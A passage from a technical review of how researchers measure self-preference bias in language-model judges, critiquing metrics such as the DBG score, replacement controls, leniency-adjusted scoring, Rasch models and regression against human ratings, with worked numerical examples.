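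The formula can give a high score even to a judge with no bias. Suppose that on every question 88% of people prefer GPT-4's answer, which is about its actual share of the votes. One person supplies the reference label and another, chosen at random, acts as the judge. The second person picks GPT-4's answer with probability 0.88 whatever the first one chose, so the formula gives 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. That is higher than GPT-4's own score, even though this judge has no answers of its own to favour.

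This is an extreme case, because real questions are not all equally contested. But people often disagree about open-ended answers. In the early tests by Zheng and colleagues, they disagreed about one time in five. When one model wins most of the votes, many of its losses will be close calls, on which a fair judge could easily disagree with the voter. This probably explains some of GPT-4's 0.52.

Wataoka and colleagues also point out that the formula treats people's verdicts as correct. If voters are biased for or against a model, a judge that shares their bias will look fair.

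A simpler measure is the difference between how often the judge picks its own answers and how often people pick them. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 89.9% of the 2,238 pairs and people picked GPT-4's in 87.6%, a difference of only 2.3 percentage points. The randomly chosen person in the example would score zero, as an unbiased judge should.

The drawback is that opposite errors cancel out. Roytburg and colleagues show this by splitting the difference into two parts:

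$$\text{Net bias} = \text{unearned credit} - \text{unrecognised merit}$$

Unearned credit is the share of all pairs in which the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and unrecognised merit is the share in which it wrongly rejects its own answer. For GPT-4, these are 7.1% and 4.8%. In the invented MATH500 counts, they are 2.9% and 4.0%. Because the second share is larger, the judge would appear to undervalue itself slightly, even though it picks 86% of its own wrong answers.

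### Verdicts of other models

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, calculate the same net difference with other models in place of people. (This is not the team that used answer keys.) They call it the *DBG score*, for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge:

$$\mathrm{DBG} = \text{own-win rate according to the judge} - \text{own-win rate according to the reference models}$$

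The reference label is the majority verdict of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The judges compared answers to 500 questions from each of three sets, covering general requests, translation from German and questions that invite common misconceptions.

When Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each compared their two sets of answers to the general requests, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 52.3% of the wins and the Llama judge gave them 50.0%. Those two figures alone don't show which judge was biased, which is why the reference is useful. The reference models gave Qwen's answers 54.5% of the wins, so the Qwen judge slightly undervalued its own answers (a score of −2.2 points) and the Llama judge overvalued its own (+4.5 points).

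*Beyond the Surface* reports that larger models are less biased. Against answers by Llama-3.1-70B, the DBG score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. But a small model could also score high because it can't tell good answers from bad ones. If the reference models preferred its answers 8% of the time and it chose at random, it would pick its own 50% of the time and score 42. Qwen2.5-0.5B probably chose almost at random. When Roytburg and colleagues tested it on the same kind of question, it gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 49.8%.

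The score can also be small for a strong model because few of its answers are worse than those of most opponents. Even if it picks most of these inferior answers, they add little undeserved credit. This helps to explain why the DBG score falls with model size, although the answer-key study found that stronger models pick their own mistakes more often.

Like the self-preference ratio, the DBG score depends on how evenly matched the two models are. The same small bias produces a score nearly three times as high when the two are equal as when the judge's answers deserve to win 90% of the time.

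#### When the reference models share the judge's tastes

The DBG score is accurate only if the reference models' biases are small or cancel out. Suppose people would pick a judge's answers 50% of the time and the judge picks them 60% of the time, so an accurate score would be 10 points. If the reference models also favour the judge's long, neatly formatted answers and pick them 58% of the time, the score falls to 2. If they prefer the opponent's style and pick the judge's answers only 45% of the time, it rises to 15. Using three reference models doesn't help if all three have the same bias.

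To reduce this risk, the team mostly tested judges from different model families than the reference models. One exception is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on the output of a DeepSeek model. Its score of 4.8 points may be too low because DeepSeek-V3 was one of the three reference models.

The team also checked the reference labels against people's verdicts on 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. The larger model won 66% of the pairs according to the reference models and 63% according to people, but the two sets of verdicts matched on only 74% of individual pairs, when chance would produce about 54%. The 3-point gap in win rates is larger than several of the DBG scores, so scores of 2 or 3 points are weak evidence of bias in either direction. Roytburg and colleagues, who reused these labels, warn against treating them as definitive and recommend human labels for future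 work.

### Pairs of equal quality

If two answers are equally good, a fair judge has no reason to pick its own more often than the other. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, published in April 2026, applies this idea to 20 models, which answered the same 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored each answer from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.25, on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers averaged the scores and treated two answers as equally good if their averages differed by no more than 0.25.

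This threshold is narrow compared with the uncertainty in the scores. When the two scoring models scored the same answer, they differed by 0.54 points on average and were within 0.25 points only 48% of the time. Averaging their scores helps, but many of the "equal" pairs must still differ in quality. To test the pairs, three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality. Their groups agreed with the automatic labels for 79.8% of the pairs, which is reasonable given that the researchers had chosen answers with similar scores.

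The remaining errors may not be random. When a generally strong model and a weak one get the same score on a question, the scoring models are more likely to have underrated the strong model's answer than overrated it. Strong judges could then be right to pick their own answers more often. The scores also reflect the preferences of GPT-5 and Gemini, so this method shares a weakness with the DBG score.

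Each judge saw every equal pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it picked its own answer both times. From this they subtracted a baseline taken from equal pairs by other models, in which they designated one answer as the target and counted how often the judge picked it both times:

$$\text{Bias} = \text{rate of picking its own answer} - \text{rate of picking a designated answer by another model}$$

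They also checked whether each model could judge at all, using 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen of the 20 models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Here are the results for six of them:

| Judge | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
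| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 13 capable judges, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavoured them by more than 8 points, and three fell in between. The extremes are too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 26 to 35 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat and from −27 to −18 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers' main conclusions also held when they varied the threshold for equal quality from 0 to 0.75 points.

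The baseline corrects for less than they claim. They intended it to remove the effects of contradictory verdicts and of general preferences, such as a liking for long answers. But by their definition, each pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, regardless of which answers it prefers, and can never exceed 50%. LongCat's baseline of 43.4% shows only that it gave consistent verdicts on about 87% of the other models' pairs. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them will score above this baseline on length alone. Asking other judges to compare the same pairs, as Awuni and colleagues did for model families, would show whether LongCat's answers appeal to other judges too or mainly to LongCat.

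The negative results are ambiguous in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may underrate its own answers, or GPT-5 and Gemini may rate them higher for qualities that Claude weights less.

The researchers found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and the later DeepSeek-V3.2 both wrote good answers, but DeepSeek-V3-0324 was nearly neutral and DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured its own answers by 22.6 points. The model that writes the best answers may therefore still be a biased judge, and a fair judge may become biased when its developer updates it.

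## How much pairwise self-preference remains when the judge's uncertainty is controlled for?

When a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one, it may be unable to tell which is right. Roytburg and colleagues argue that earlier studies often wrongly counted such errors as self-preference. A judge that guesses will pick the wrong answer half the time, whether that answer is its own or another model's.

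The judge's uncertainty is especially likely to distort measures of harmful self-preference, because they use only questions that the judge got wrong, which are likely to be the hardest for it.

### Replacing the judge's own answer

Roytburg and colleagues propose a control that keeps the judge, the question and the opposing answer the same, but replaces the judge's own losing answer with another model's losing answer. On mathematics problems, a losing answer is a wrong one. On open-ended tasks, it is one that the reference label ranks below the opposing answer. Since neither answer is now the judge's own, its votes for the replacement show how often it chooses a losing answer for reasons other than self-preference.

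The measure is the difference between two vote probabilities:

$$d = p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{replacement}}$$

For a given question, *p*<sub>own</sub> is the probability that the judge votes for its own losing answer over the opposing one, averaged over both answer orders. *p*<sub>replacement</sub> is the same probability with the replacement in place of the judge's answer. If several other models also failed the question, the researchers average the judge's votes for all their answers.

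In this example, the correct answer to a mathematics problem is 24. The opponent answered 24, the judge answered 18, and two other models answered 20 and 36. The probabilities in the example are invented.

| Wrong answer shown beside the correct one | Vote for it when shown first | Vote for it when shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own (18) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Replacement (20) | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
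| Replacement (36) | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Without the control, this question adds 0.60 to the judge's harmful self-preference. The control subtracts the average of the two replacements, 0.49, so the question then adds 0.11.

A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference over *N* cases is larger than chance would explain:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(d)/N}}$$

The one-sided test checks only whether the judge prefers its own answers. If 25 questions give an average difference of 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is 0.05 and *t* is 2.2. Without self-preference, a *t* at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.40, *t* falls to 1.4 and the same average could easily be chance.

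### What was left of four earlier studies

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four studies with this control, using 16 models and 37,448 pairs of answers. Three were the answer-key study by Chen and colleagues, the study of open-ended tasks in *Beyond the Surface* and the study of news summaries by Panickssery and colleagues. In the fourth, *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025), models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices.

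On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. Of the 54 results, each for one judge on one task, 28 remained statistically significant. The averages conceal large differences between judges:

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own losing answer (%) | Votes for replacements (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions (MMLU) | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
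| Gemma-2-9B | General requests | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3 | 28.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 30.6 | 35.7 | −5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5 | 41.1 | −7.6 |

Llama-3.3-70B often accepts another model's wrong answers to factual questions, but it accepts its own wrong answers far more often. Llama-3.2-3B is slightly less likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's, so its original 30.6% is not evidence of self-preference.

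Self-preference also varied by task. Only two of the 11 judges still significantly favoured their own wrong answers in mathematics, compared with seven on factual questions and seven in programming.

The control also changes which judges look most biased. In programming, Qwen2.5-3B had the highest rate of votes for its own wrong answers, 50.1%, but after the control its remaining self-preference was the lowest of the 11 judges, at −0.4 points. Qwen2.5-72B rose from a tie for eighth (25.8%) to first (10.3 points).

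The reversal is clearest for general requests, where six Qwen2.5 judges compared their answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B:

| Judge's size (billions of parameters) | Votes for its own losing answer (%) | Difference after the control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 | 35.8 | 3.3 |
| 14 | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3 | 11.9 |

*Beyond the Surface* concluded that larger models are less biased. These results suggest that the smallest judges were mostly guessing, while the larger ones made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes tended to favour their own answers.

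### What the 89.6% means

The figure is the average of the percentage reductions in the separate results. Roytburg and colleagues' conference summary instead describes it as the share of reported instances that show no sign of true self-preference. That can't be right if 28 of 54 results are still significant.

Even as an average reduction, 89.6% makes the remaining bias look smaller than it is. The starting figure includes every vote for the judge's own wrong answer, including votes that a guessing judge would cast. If a judge always picked its own wrong answer and picked the replacement answers 40% of the time, it would be as biased as possible, but the control would still reduce its measured self-preference by 40%.

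Excluding the news summaries, which have a separate problem, the published results average 38.8% for the judges' own losing answers and 34.0% for the replacements, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. That average includes judges with negative differences, which offset the positive ones. Among the 28 significant results, the average difference is 10.1 points, which is large enough to matter in a close contest.

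Roytburg and colleagues offer further evidence from *entropy*, a measure of how undecided the judge is, which is highest when it gives both answers a probability of 50%. Judges that were undecided about their own losing answers tended to be undecided about the replacements too, with a correlation of 0.85. The team takes this as a sign that self-preference doesn't cause the judges' uncertainty. But this is weak evidence against bias, because entropy doesn't show which answer the judge favours. A judge that gives its own wrong answer a probability of 60% and the replacement 40% has the same entropy in both comparisons, even though it favours its own answer by 20 percentage points.

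### Are the replacements equally wrong?

The control works only if the judge's own answer and the replacement are equally hard to reject, and they may not be. A strong model might fail a problem by making a slip in the last line of a good solution, while a weaker one misunderstands the question. Even a fair judge would find the slip harder to spot, so the control would show a preference for the strong model's own answer where none exists. If the judge is a weak model, the replacements could be more convincing than its own answer, and the control could hide a real preference.

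This is a serious alternative explanation because it would produce much the same pattern as the results, in which large models tend to have positive differences and small models tend to have differences near or below zero.

To check whether the replacements came from models of similar ability, Roytburg and colleagues compared each judge's win rate with the average win rate of the models that supplied its replacements, and found a correlation of 0.85. This suggests that the models are similar in ability overall, but it doesn't show that their wrong answers to a particular question are equally plausible.

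Two stricter checks come closer. In one, the team used only the two models nearest to the judge in accuracy. In the other, they used only replacements that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. These are the differences in percentage points for four judges, averaged over the three tests with answer keys:

| Judge | All replacements | Two models closest in accuracy | Same wrong answer |
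|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 | 3.9 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.2 | −6.1 | −4.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that their findings hold whichever replacements they use. The signs do agree for these four judges, but the sizes vary a lot. With replacements from the two closest models, the differences for Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B are no larger than about one standard error, so they could be chance. Some of what the main control leaves behind may therefore reflect a gap in ability. (The figures for all replacements also don't match the averages of the main results, which would be 9.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, so the table is more useful for comparing methods than for measuring bias.)

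A mismatch can badly distort the result. On the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own losing summaries about half the time but for the replacements 67 to 70% of the time, differences of around −20 points. GPT-4's replacements came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and it may well have picked them because they were better. Its negative result is therefore poor evidence that it undervalues its own work.

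#### Agreement with a mistake

A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because it repeats the same mistake when judging. If it evaluates option B as correct, it will tend to choose B whoever wrote the explanation. A replacement answer that chose option C is equally wrong, but it doesn't match the judge's evaluation. The control would then count the judge's mistake about the question as self-preference.

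Mahbub and Feng found evidence that both belief and style affect self-preference. Replacing two words in a judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to pick that answer when it was wrong. They then had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agrees with once the styles match.

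They also swapped the explanations, pairing the judge's chosen option with the competitor's reasoning and the competitor's option with the judge's reasoning. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the competitor's correct option when their own reasoning supported it, so their choices depended on more than which option they had originally chosen.

Replacements with the same wrong answer help separate the judge's belief in an answer from other causes of its preference, because the judge should agree with both conclusions equally. If belief explained everything, the difference would disappear. It fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, hardly changed for Qwen2.5-32B, and rose for Llama-3.3-70B, so something else, perhaps wording or the steps of the argument, must account for at least part of the preference. Mahbub and Feng doubt that anyone could eliminate the role of belief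 entirely, since a judge has to rely on its beliefs about what is true.

#### Replacements from related models

The control could also hide part of the bias if a judge favours its whole model family and the replacement comes from that family, because it subtracts the votes for the replacement. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without replacements from the judge's family. The average difference changed by only about 0.3 points, so this doesn't seem to be a major problem.

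### Few mistakes and repeated questions

Qwen2.5-72B's 20 cases in mathematics are spread over six opponents. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, it gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 96.5% and the replacements 57.7%, a difference of 38.8 points. Against Mistral-7B, the figures were 99.6% and 94.7%, a difference of 4.9 points. With so few cases per opponent, the average difference of 20 points is a rough estimate, even though it was highly statistically significant.

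A small sample can also hide a bias. Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own wrong answers in mathematics by 9.4 points, but with only 29 cases the difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.051). Llama-3.1-8B's difference in programming was only 1.0 point but was significant. About half the results lost significance, but this doesn't mean that half the judges are unbiased.

Some other samples look larger than they are. The result for Qwen2.5-0.5B on general requests covers 1,476 cases against one opponent, but *Beyond the Surface* used only 500 questions for that task, so the same questions must appear several times, probably with different replacements. Answers to the same question tend to produce similar votes, and a t-test that treats those votes as independent can make a small difference look more certain than it is.

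*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between two descriptions of a product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by one of the five models. Żatuchin checked whether each judge chose its own descriptions more often than other models' descriptions when the human-written alternative was the same. This resembles the replacement control, except that neither description is wrong.

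Treating all 21,828 choices as separate evidence gave a highly significant preference for the judge's own text. But results varied much more between combinations of judge and writer than chance would predict, so Żatuchin compared the averages for each combination instead. The preference was then 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6) and no longer significant. The experiment could reliably detect only preferences of 3.4 points or more.

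The judges strongly favoured text by models in general. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77 to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. In a study that compared each judge's text only with human writing, this shared preference could easily look like self-preference. The replacement control avoids this problem because the replacements are also written by models.

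### When models supply the reference labels

On open-ended tasks, an answer labelled the loser may be the better one. Roytburg and colleagues found that the three reference models from *Beyond the Surface* agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.60 to 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Replacing the answer fixes this only if the labels are wrong equally often for the judge's answers and the replacements. Suppose 25% of the judge's answers labelled as losses were really wins, compared with 15% of the replacements labelled as losses. A judge that always voted correctly would pick its own answer 25% of the time and the replacement 15% of the time, so the control would wrongly show a 10-point self-preference.

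All six results on translation and truthfulness remained significant, with differences of 3.1 to 12.3 points. Errors in the labels could produce differences of that size, so these results are weaker evidence of bias than those on mathematics, facts and programming, where correctness is determined by an answer key.

### Vote probabilities are not verdicts

Because Roytburg and colleagues average probabilities and Chen and colleagues count verdicts, their figures for harmful self-preference can differ even for the same judge and test:

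| Judge and test | Verdicts (%) | Probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 32.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 73.4 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, programming | 62.7 | 25.8 |

The counting method alone can have a large effect, though other differences between the two experiments may also contribute. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.45 to its own answer, 0.40 to the opponent's and 0.15 to a tie in both orders, Chen and colleagues count a full vote for its own answer, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 0.45.

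Roytburg and colleagues report the difference that remains after the control only in probabilities, so their results can't show how many verdicts on a leaderboard self-preference would change. Suppose two judges can't declare a tie. The first gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.55 and the replacement 0.45 in both orders, so a difference of only 10 points changes its verdict from the wrong answer to the correct one. The second gives them 0.95 and 0.75, a difference of 20 points, but picks the wrong answer both times.

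## What changes when each answer receives its own score?

When a judge scores answers one at a time, its leniency no longer cancels out as it does in a pairwise comparison. A judge that gives its own answer 4.5 out of 5 may be biased, may be generous to everyone, or may have written a very good answer.

### Separating quality, leniency and the bonus

A simple model splits each score into three parts:

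$$s_{jm} = q_m + \ell_j + b_j\,[j = m]$$

Here *s* is the score that judge *j* gives to model *m*'s answer, *q* is the answer's quality, *ℓ* is the judge's leniency and *b* is the bonus the judge gives its own answers. The bracket is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. The equation leaves out random error because that error shrinks when researchers average over many questions.

Suppose a judge scores its own answer and another model's. Subtracting one score from the other removes the judge's leniency but leaves the difference in quality:

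$$s_{jj} - s_{jm} = (q_j - q_m) + b_j$$

A pairwise choice has the same weakness. The alternative is to keep the answer the same and compare the judge's score with another judge's. That removes quality but leaves the difference in leniency:

$$s_{jj} - s_{kj} = (\ell_j - \ell_k) + b_j$$

Doing both subtractions leaves only the bonus, provided that judge *k* wrote neither answer:

$$(s_{jj} - s_{jm}) - (s_{kj} - s_{km}) = b_j$$

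If judge *k* did write the other answer, the result is the sum of the two judges' bonuses.

Suppose a judge is one point stricter than a panel of other judges and gives its own answers a 0.4-point bonus. Its answer deserves 3.5 and the other answer 3.0.

| | Judge's own answer | Other answer | Own minus other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 3.5 − 1.0 + 0.4 = 2.9 | 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Panel's score | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
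| Judge minus panel | −0.6 | −1.0 | **0.4** |

The judge marks its own answer down by 0.6 points and everyone else's by 1 point, so someone who looked only at its own answer would miss that it is harsher on the others. The judge's two scores alone show a preference of 0.9 points for its own answer, but more than half of that gap reflects a real difference in quality.

Ansari and colleagues compare different judges' scores for the same answer, so a judge's leniency affects their results. The difference between a judge's score for its own answers and the outside judges' average ranged from +0.67 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to −0.75 for GPT-5.6 Terra, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-5.6 Terra nevertheless ranked itself higher than the outside judges ranked it. Ansari and colleagues warn that half a point from a generous judge doesn't mean the same as half a point from a strict one.

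The average of the eight published differences is easier to interpret than the individual figures. When every judge scores every answer, differences in leniency cancel out in the average, because a lenient judge raises its own figure and lowers the others' by the same total. The average is about 0.17 points. If the simple model holds, this is the average bonus, though it doesn't show which judges give it.

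### How large are differences in leniency?

Differences in leniency between judges can easily be larger than the bias that researchers want to measure. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient and the strictest judge differed by 219 points on average, even though all 12 judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Leniency also changed by up to 133 points between versions of a model, so a correction for leniency may stop working when a developer updates the judge.

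*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) shows how leniency can look like self-preference. Three judges assessed replies by 25 models to people in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Each score was the share of the clinicians' criteria that a reply met, weighted by importance. Llama 4 Maverick gave its own replies much higher scores than the other judges did, but it was lenient towards all the models, by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the team adjusted for leniency and quality, Llama's bonus for its own replies was −0.009, and it ranked them last of the 25. The bonuses for Claude Opus 4.8 (+0.012) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.004) were also within the usual variation.

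With only three judges, this method understates the bonus a judge gives its own replies. The bonus raises the average score of those replies, which the method counts as quality, and slightly raises the average score the judge gives, which the method counts as leniency. With three judges and 25 models, the method measures only 2/3 × 24/25, or 64%, of the bonus. Correcting for this would raise Claude's estimated bonus to about 0.019, which is still small compared with the differences in leniency.

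### When the effects don't add up

The double subtraction works only if a judge's leniency and its bonus add the same number of points to every answer, which real scales often prevent.

Suppose a judge can give only whole-number scores and would rate its own answer 3.7 without a bonus. A bonus of 0.2 raises this to 3.9, but both round to 4. Over many questions, the bonus will push some answers across a rounding boundary and may show up in the average. But if most answers fall in the same narrow range, few will cross a boundary and the bonus will stay hidden.

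A maximum score has a similar effect. An answer that deserves 4.9 out of 5 can't receive a bonus of more than 0.1. This mostly conceals favouritism by strong models, because their answers already deserve scores near the maximum.

Coarse scales and ceilings also produce ties, which matter when researchers convert scores into wins and losses. Pombal and colleagues converted scores this way in a test of whether answers follow simple instructions. When a judge overrated its own answer against one that deserved a higher score, the two answers tied in 88 to 98% of cases, depending on the judge. Counting only undeserved wins would have missed these ties.

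#### Judges that stretch or squeeze the scale

Judges also differ in how far apart they place good and bad answers. If each judge multiplies quality by its own factor *β*, the double subtraction no longer isolates the bonus:

$$b_j + (\beta_j - \beta_k)(q_j - q_m)$$

If the panel has a factor of 1, the judge has a factor of 1.5, and the judge's answer is better by 0.8, an unbiased judge would appear to give its own answer a bonus of 0.4. A weak model that compresses the scale would also appear biased, because it would score its own poor answers too close to the good ones.

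In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then scored all the selections from 1 to 7. The ingredients were ready-made sentences, so no judge could favour its own writing style. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models', while Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 points lower. But most judges liked Kimi's selections, so its gap partly reflected their quality.

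The team then used a regression to control for each judge's leniency and the quality of each model's selections. This left a statistically significant average bonus of 0.18 points. But two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores, and without them the bonus fell to 0.003. A judge that gives almost everything a 6 will also give its own selections a 6. If other judges rate those selections poorly, the regression counts the judge's near-uniform scoring as favouritism.

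Despite that near-zero average, some judges may well have favoured themselves while others did the opposite. When the team kept all ten judges and let the bonus differ between them, the average was still not significant, but the bonuses varied considerably, with standard deviations of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the criterion.

#### Modelling the steps of the scale

Educational researchers have long dealt with strict examiners and uneven scales by using *many-facet Rasch models*. These predict how likely an examiner is to give one score instead of the next one down. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies such a model to summaries scored from 1 to 5:

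$$\log \frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta - \rho - \delta - \tau_c$$

Here *θ* is the quality of the summary, *ρ* the strictness of the judge, *δ* the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and *τ* the difficulty of moving from score *c* to the next one. The effects still add up, but in log-odds instead of points. Researchers could add a term to the right-hand side for any bonus the judge gives its own answers.

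A model that measures favouritism on the log-odds scale handles ceilings better than subtracting scores does. Suppose an answer will get either a 4 or the maximum score of 5. If the two are equally likely, a bonus of 0.5 on the log-odds scale raises the chance of a 5 from 50% to 62%, which adds 0.12 points on average. If the chance of a 5 is already 95%, the same bonus raises it to 97% and adds only 0.02 points. The model can treat both as the same amount of favouritism, while subtracting scores would show less in the second case.

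This model doesn't correct for judges that stretch the scale, because it assumes that all judges respond equally strongly to quality. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the same kind of model to ratings of hate speech, argues that researchers should treat a poor fit as information about the raters or the questions rather than adjust the model until it fits.

### Using human scores as the reference

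Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimate the bonus with a regression that allows for both leniency and stretching. Nine models, from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families, answered 596 prompts and then judged all the answers on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. Three trained people also scored each answer, and their average served as the measure of its quality. The regression is:

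$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{relative}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

- *S̃* is the judge's score and *S* the human score for the same answer.
- *α* is a constant, *δ* is the judge's leniency and *β* shows how strongly its scores follow the human ones.
- *γ* is the self-preference bias, which applies only to the judge's own answers.
- *λ* is the family preference, which applies to answers by related models but not to the judge's own.
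- *η* allows for differences between the six qualities, and *ε* is random error.

In one of the team's simulated examples, *β* is 0.8, *γ* is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. The regression can detect this 0.25 difference even if the judge's answers are generally better or worse than the others, because it compares answers with the same human score.

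GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially for faithfulness to the source. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

The biases were only around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the judges gave most models average scores between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bias of that size can decide which model comes first. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, were about 0.02 apart.

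#### What the regression assumes

The method treats the human scores as an accurate and unbiased measure of quality. If people and AI judges differ in some other preference, such as for longer answers, the regression may count that difference as self-preference. When the team added length to the regression, the estimates hardly changed.

Random errors in the human scores are harder to dismiss. They make *β* too small, so the regression corrects for only part of the difference in quality and assigns the rest to *γ*. Suppose a judge's answers really are 0.04 better than its rivals' and the errors lower *β* from 1 to 0.5. The regression would then show a bias of 0.02 for a fair judge, as large as the biases the team found.

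The human scores contained some noise. All three people gave the same score 81% of the time, but mostly because high scores were common. Their agreement averaged 0.28 on a measure that allows for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues removed the weakest models from the data, the estimated bias fell slightly for every judge. They attribute this to the narrower range of quality, but one would also expect it if some of the estimated bias came from differences in quality that had not been corrected for.

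Other checks support the main results. The biases of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained significant when the team excluded the weakest models. The overall pattern was similar when the team used scores from other models instead of human scores. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also still favoured themselves when the team used a regression for ordered categories. The direction of these biases is therefore more certain than their size.

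### Standardising a table of scores

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* has every judge score every model's answers, which helps separate favouritism from quality. The paper avoids pairwise judgments because they mix the two, but scores from a single judge mix them as well.

Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images, and all 12 scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with human-written captions for reference and once without. The team rescaled the scores from 0 to 1 and put the averages in a table with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. The judges' overall averages ranged from 0.49 for Molmo to 0.82 for DeepSeek-VL2, so raw scores from different judges were not comparable.

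The team then standardised the table twice, each time subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Standardising each judge's scores removes differences in leniency and, unlike the simple double subtraction, gives every judge's scores the same spread. Standardising the results again for each writer removes differences in caption quality. A positive result for a judge's own captions means that the judge rated them higher, relative to its usual scores, than the average judge did.

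All 12 models had positive results, which ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B with the human-written captions as the reference. This is good evidence that these judges generally favoured their own captions, but it doesn't show by how many points. The last step divides by how much the judges disagree about a writer, so a tiny bonus can produce a large result if they otherwise agree. With 12 judges, no result can exceed about 3.3, however large the bias. InternVL's 3.02 therefore means that its score for its own captions stood out sharply from the other judges' scores, which may have been close together.

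One unusual judge can also distort a result. LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen's captions such low scores that it increased the spread and made Qwen's preference for itself look smaller. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's result rose from 0.49 to 0.93. Showing the judges human-written captions also affected the results. Molmo's was 2.62 with those captions and 0.86 without them.

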